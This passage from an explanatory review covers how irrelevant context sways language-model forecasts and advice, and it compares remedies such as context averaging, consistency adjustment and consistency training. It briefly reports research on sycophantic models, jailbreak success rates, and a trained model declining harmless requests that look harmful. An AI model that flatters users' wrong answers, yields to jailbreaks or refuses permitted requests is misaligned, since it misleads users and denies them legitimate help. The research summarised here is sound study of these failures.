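A standard format can also help when a model turns a probability into advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each prompt had two versions, one stating the chance of success, such as 60%, and the other stating the 40% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.6% switched between yes and no. The most common difference was a recommendation of "uncertain" when the prompt stated the chance of success and "no" when it stated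 the chance of not succeeding.

The prompt supplied the probabilities, so this experiment did not test how stable the models' own forecasts are. It does show that stable forecasts would not guarantee stable advice.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues then tried two remedies on three of the models. With conversational prompts, the recommendation differed between the two prompts 34.2% of the time. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced this to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% disagreement between repeated answers to one prompt. The second remedy probably works because it makes the two prompts almost identical, so the models themselves may be as sensitive to framing as before. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also point out that consistent advice could still be bad.

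### Does more reasoning help?

On benchmark questions, step-by-step reasoning made models less sensitive to gibberish but made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to the date. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, its INS on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. The drops were smaller on SimpleQA, where INS fell from 3.1 to 1.7 and WTD from 11.8 to 7.6. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable at its low reasoning setting, which used only about 130 reasoning tokens per question. Going from medium to high did not reduce its WTD any further.

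Much of the difference may come from how the two teams measured sensitivity. INS compares 20 answers with 20 others and subtracts the noise floor. The date experiment used one reasoned answer per question and date, with deterministic settings. Only the date could change an answer, but a new date that alters one early word in effect resamples the rest of the reasoning. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each of 285 questions and every new date resampled its answers, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points across dates, even if no date made any question harder. That is over three times the 0.5 points for Llama's answers without reasoning. INS also averages over the ten passages first, which lets opposite effects cancel.

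The models also differ, since GPT-4.1 is much more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and may be better at detecting its own mistakes. Output length could matter too, because a small early change has more chances to spread in a longer answer. Testing a single model with and without reasoning could help explain the difference, if the test used several dates and passages and collected many answers to each prompt.

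Reasoning seems to help most when a model can check its work. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors after gibberish, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Reasoning may have helped less on SimpleQA because a model can't work out a fact it fails to recall. Forecasts need facts, arithmetic and judgment, so these results don't show how much reasoning would stabilize them. Irrelevant text can also shorten the reasoning. At its high setting, gpt-oss-120b used 20% fewer reasoning tokens after gibberish, although its accuracy hardly changed.

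### Averaging over irrelevant contexts

If irrelevant details push a forecast in random directions, a developer can ask the question several times with different details and average the answers. Suppose each forecast has three errors: a bias $b$ that all the contexts share, an effect particular to the context with standard deviation $\tau$, and sampling noise with standard deviation $s$. The average of $k$ forecasts, each with a new randomly chosen context, has an expected squared error of

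$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{k}.$$

If the developer repeats the question in a single context, only the sampling noise averages out, and the expected squared error is $b^2 + \tau^2 + s^2/k$. The table gives the square roots of both expected squared errors, in percentage points, for $b = 4$, $\tau = 5$ and $s = 4$.

| Forecasts averaged | New context each time | Same context each time |
|---|---|---|
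| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few contexts, and adding more cannot bring the error below the shared bias of 4 points. Such a bias could well occur, since the paragraphs about a table, a bottle and other objects all moved one model's political answers to the right, and averaging over them would have kept that shift. Mixing different kinds of context helps only if their biases differ. A tester can estimate the shared bias with questions whose true probability is known, such as those about marbles.

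Averaging over $k$ versions of the prompt takes $k$ times as much computation, but it should not make the model less responsive to real evidence. That evidence appears in every version, so its effect remains in the average.

### Making related forecasts agree

Paleka and colleagues tested a related method on real forecasting questions. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* works in three steps:

1. Write one or more questions that are logically related to the original, such as a rewording or the opposite event.
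2. Ask the model for a probability for each.
3. Adjust the probabilities until they are consistent, and return the adjusted answer to the original question.

The adjusted probabilities are the market prices that would remain after a trader made the largest possible guaranteed profit. For two wordings of the same question, this means averaging the two forecasts in log odds. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the adjusted forecasts are about 45% and 55%.

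The adjustment doesn't guarantee consistency, because the method compares each question with a different related question. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, its rewording 60%, and a rewording of that rewording 70%. The adjusted forecasts for the first two are about 55% and 65%, which still differ. Applying the method to its own output narrows the gap.

Paleka and colleagues applied it up to four times to GPT-4o mini, on questions generated from news articles. The table shows the Brier score and the average violation of four consistency rules, measured by the trader's guaranteed profit. Lower values are better throughout.

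| Version, after four rounds | Opposites add up to 100% | Rewordings match | "A and B" within its limits | A times "B, given A" equals "A and B" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Adjusted for opposites | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Adjusted for rewordings | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Adjusted for both | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.202 |

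Each version became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on the others. Adjusting for opposites nearly eliminated the inconsistency between opposite questions, but it more than doubled the violation of the rule about conditional probabilities and made the forecasts less accurate. One possible reason is that the model handles negative questions badly, in which case the adjustment mixes a worse forecast into a better one.

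Adjusting for rewordings slightly improved the Brier score. Most of the gain, from 0.185 to 0.176, came in the first round, which averages just two forecasts. Averaging could produce this gain by cancelling random error, if each forecast had an independent error of about 13 percentage points. A version based on how the forecast depends on a second event did about as well, at 0.173. But Paleka and colleagues report no reliable gain in accuracy across the versions.

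Cost also limits the method. Using all ten rules once takes 49 model calls per question, which costs about $0.02 with GPT-4o mini. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

*Consistency training* changes the model itself, so that it answers alike with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In the first, they recorded the model's answer to a plain question, added a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway. In the second, they trained the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue to match the original model's activations on the plain prompt. If $h$ stands for the activations, the training minimises the average of

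$$\lVert h_{\text{trained}}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{plain prompt})\rVert^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens that follow the cue.

Both versions made models less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, and neither lowered accuracy on MMLU. With the second version, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, up from 49%.

Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. After the first version of training, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time, but as a side effect the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After the second version, it answered 88.3% of these requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much.

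Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of consistency training, using cues such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. All four reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. When a model would have answered a question wrongly without a cue, training made it about as reluctant to accept the right answer to that question as to accept another wrong one.

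That may be rational. The suggestions were right in only 20% of the training questions, and a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time, so there was little reason to trust them. But the same model will be less accurate with better-informed users if it still ignores their suggestions. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 25%, and the user, who is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, suggests B. The probability should rise to 70%, but a model that has learned to ignore suggestions would leave it at 25%.

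Gupta and colleagues tried to teach this distinction by shifting the training answers towards the suggestion, assuming it had a stated chance of being right. The models stayed more responsive to correct suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less.

The protection also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the wrong suggestions' influence. The attention heads that carry a cue to the answer also stayed in use, since replacing their activations with those from a prompt without the cue corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors. A developer who trains a forecaster to ignore text above the question therefore can't assume that it will ignore the same text below it.

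One apparent success came partly from a version of the program that always answers 50%, regardless of context. After one kind of training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model that favours D will seem to resist any cue suggesting A, B or C.

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary.

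Other designs might suit forecasting better. Imran and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained models to follow a suggestion equally often across different versions of a prompt, without dictating the wording of the answer. The training largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the suggestion, which helps anyone checking for its influence. The method doesn't need a version of the prompt without the suggestion, so it could in principle work for a cue that nobody can remove, such as a date. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes training models to give the same answers to users with different backgrounds, but only on tasks where the background is irrelevant, and someone would still have to decide which tasks those are.

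Gupta and colleagues also cite an experiment that rewarded models for correct answers when the cue was right half the time. Those models maintained their performance on prompts where the cue was right. The equivalent for forecasts would be to reward a good Brier score on prompts that mix relevant and irrelevant additions, so that a model would lose reward by ignoring all of them.

### Models may already respond too little

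Suppressing context is riskier if models already give new evidence too little weight. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tested whether they do, using EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. Small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave a forecast before and after reading the news. The paper compared each change with the change in the combined forecast of Metaculus users, and classed both as up, down or unchanged.

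The model that agreed most often with the users moved its forecast in the same direction as theirs only 35% of the time. The models' updates were often too conservative or inconsistent, according to the paper. Yet agreement rose from 34% to 49% when one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was asked which way the news should move the forecast. The model seems to have recognised evidence without adjusting its probability suitably. Agreement fell for the two larger reasoning models when they were given all the news so far instead of only the latest item.

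These results are direct evidence on forecasts, but they don't cover current large models, and the comparison with people is imperfect. The Metaculus users may have reacted to other news. The paper also rescaled their probability $P$ with the formula

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+\log_2 P)}},$$

which turns 100% into 73%, so the sizes of the human and model changes are not directly comparable. The stated date changed along with the news, too. A third prompt with the later date and no news would show how much of each change came from the date alone.

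### Reporting invariance and responsiveness together

A remedy that halves the effect of all added text, relevant or not, would look like a success in a test of invariance alone. A fair report needs to show both how far the forecast moves after irrelevant changes, with sampling noise removed, and how far it moves after matched relevant changes, compared with the correct amount. The results below are invented for the flight question, where the relevant sentence should raise the forecast by 9 points. The last column averages the squared errors from one irrelevant and one relevant addition.

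| Forecaster | Shift after an irrelevant sentence | Shift after the relevant sentence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Always answers 30% | 0 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Trained to give added text half the weight | 2 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Original model, averaged over ten contexts | 1.3 | 8 | 1.3 |

The trained model is twice as stable as the original but less accurate overall. Averaging improves stability and keeps the response to evidence, though the last row assumes that the contexts share no bias. With these numbers, halving the weight of all added text would improve overall accuracy only if more than two thirds of the additions the forecaster usually reads were irrelevant.
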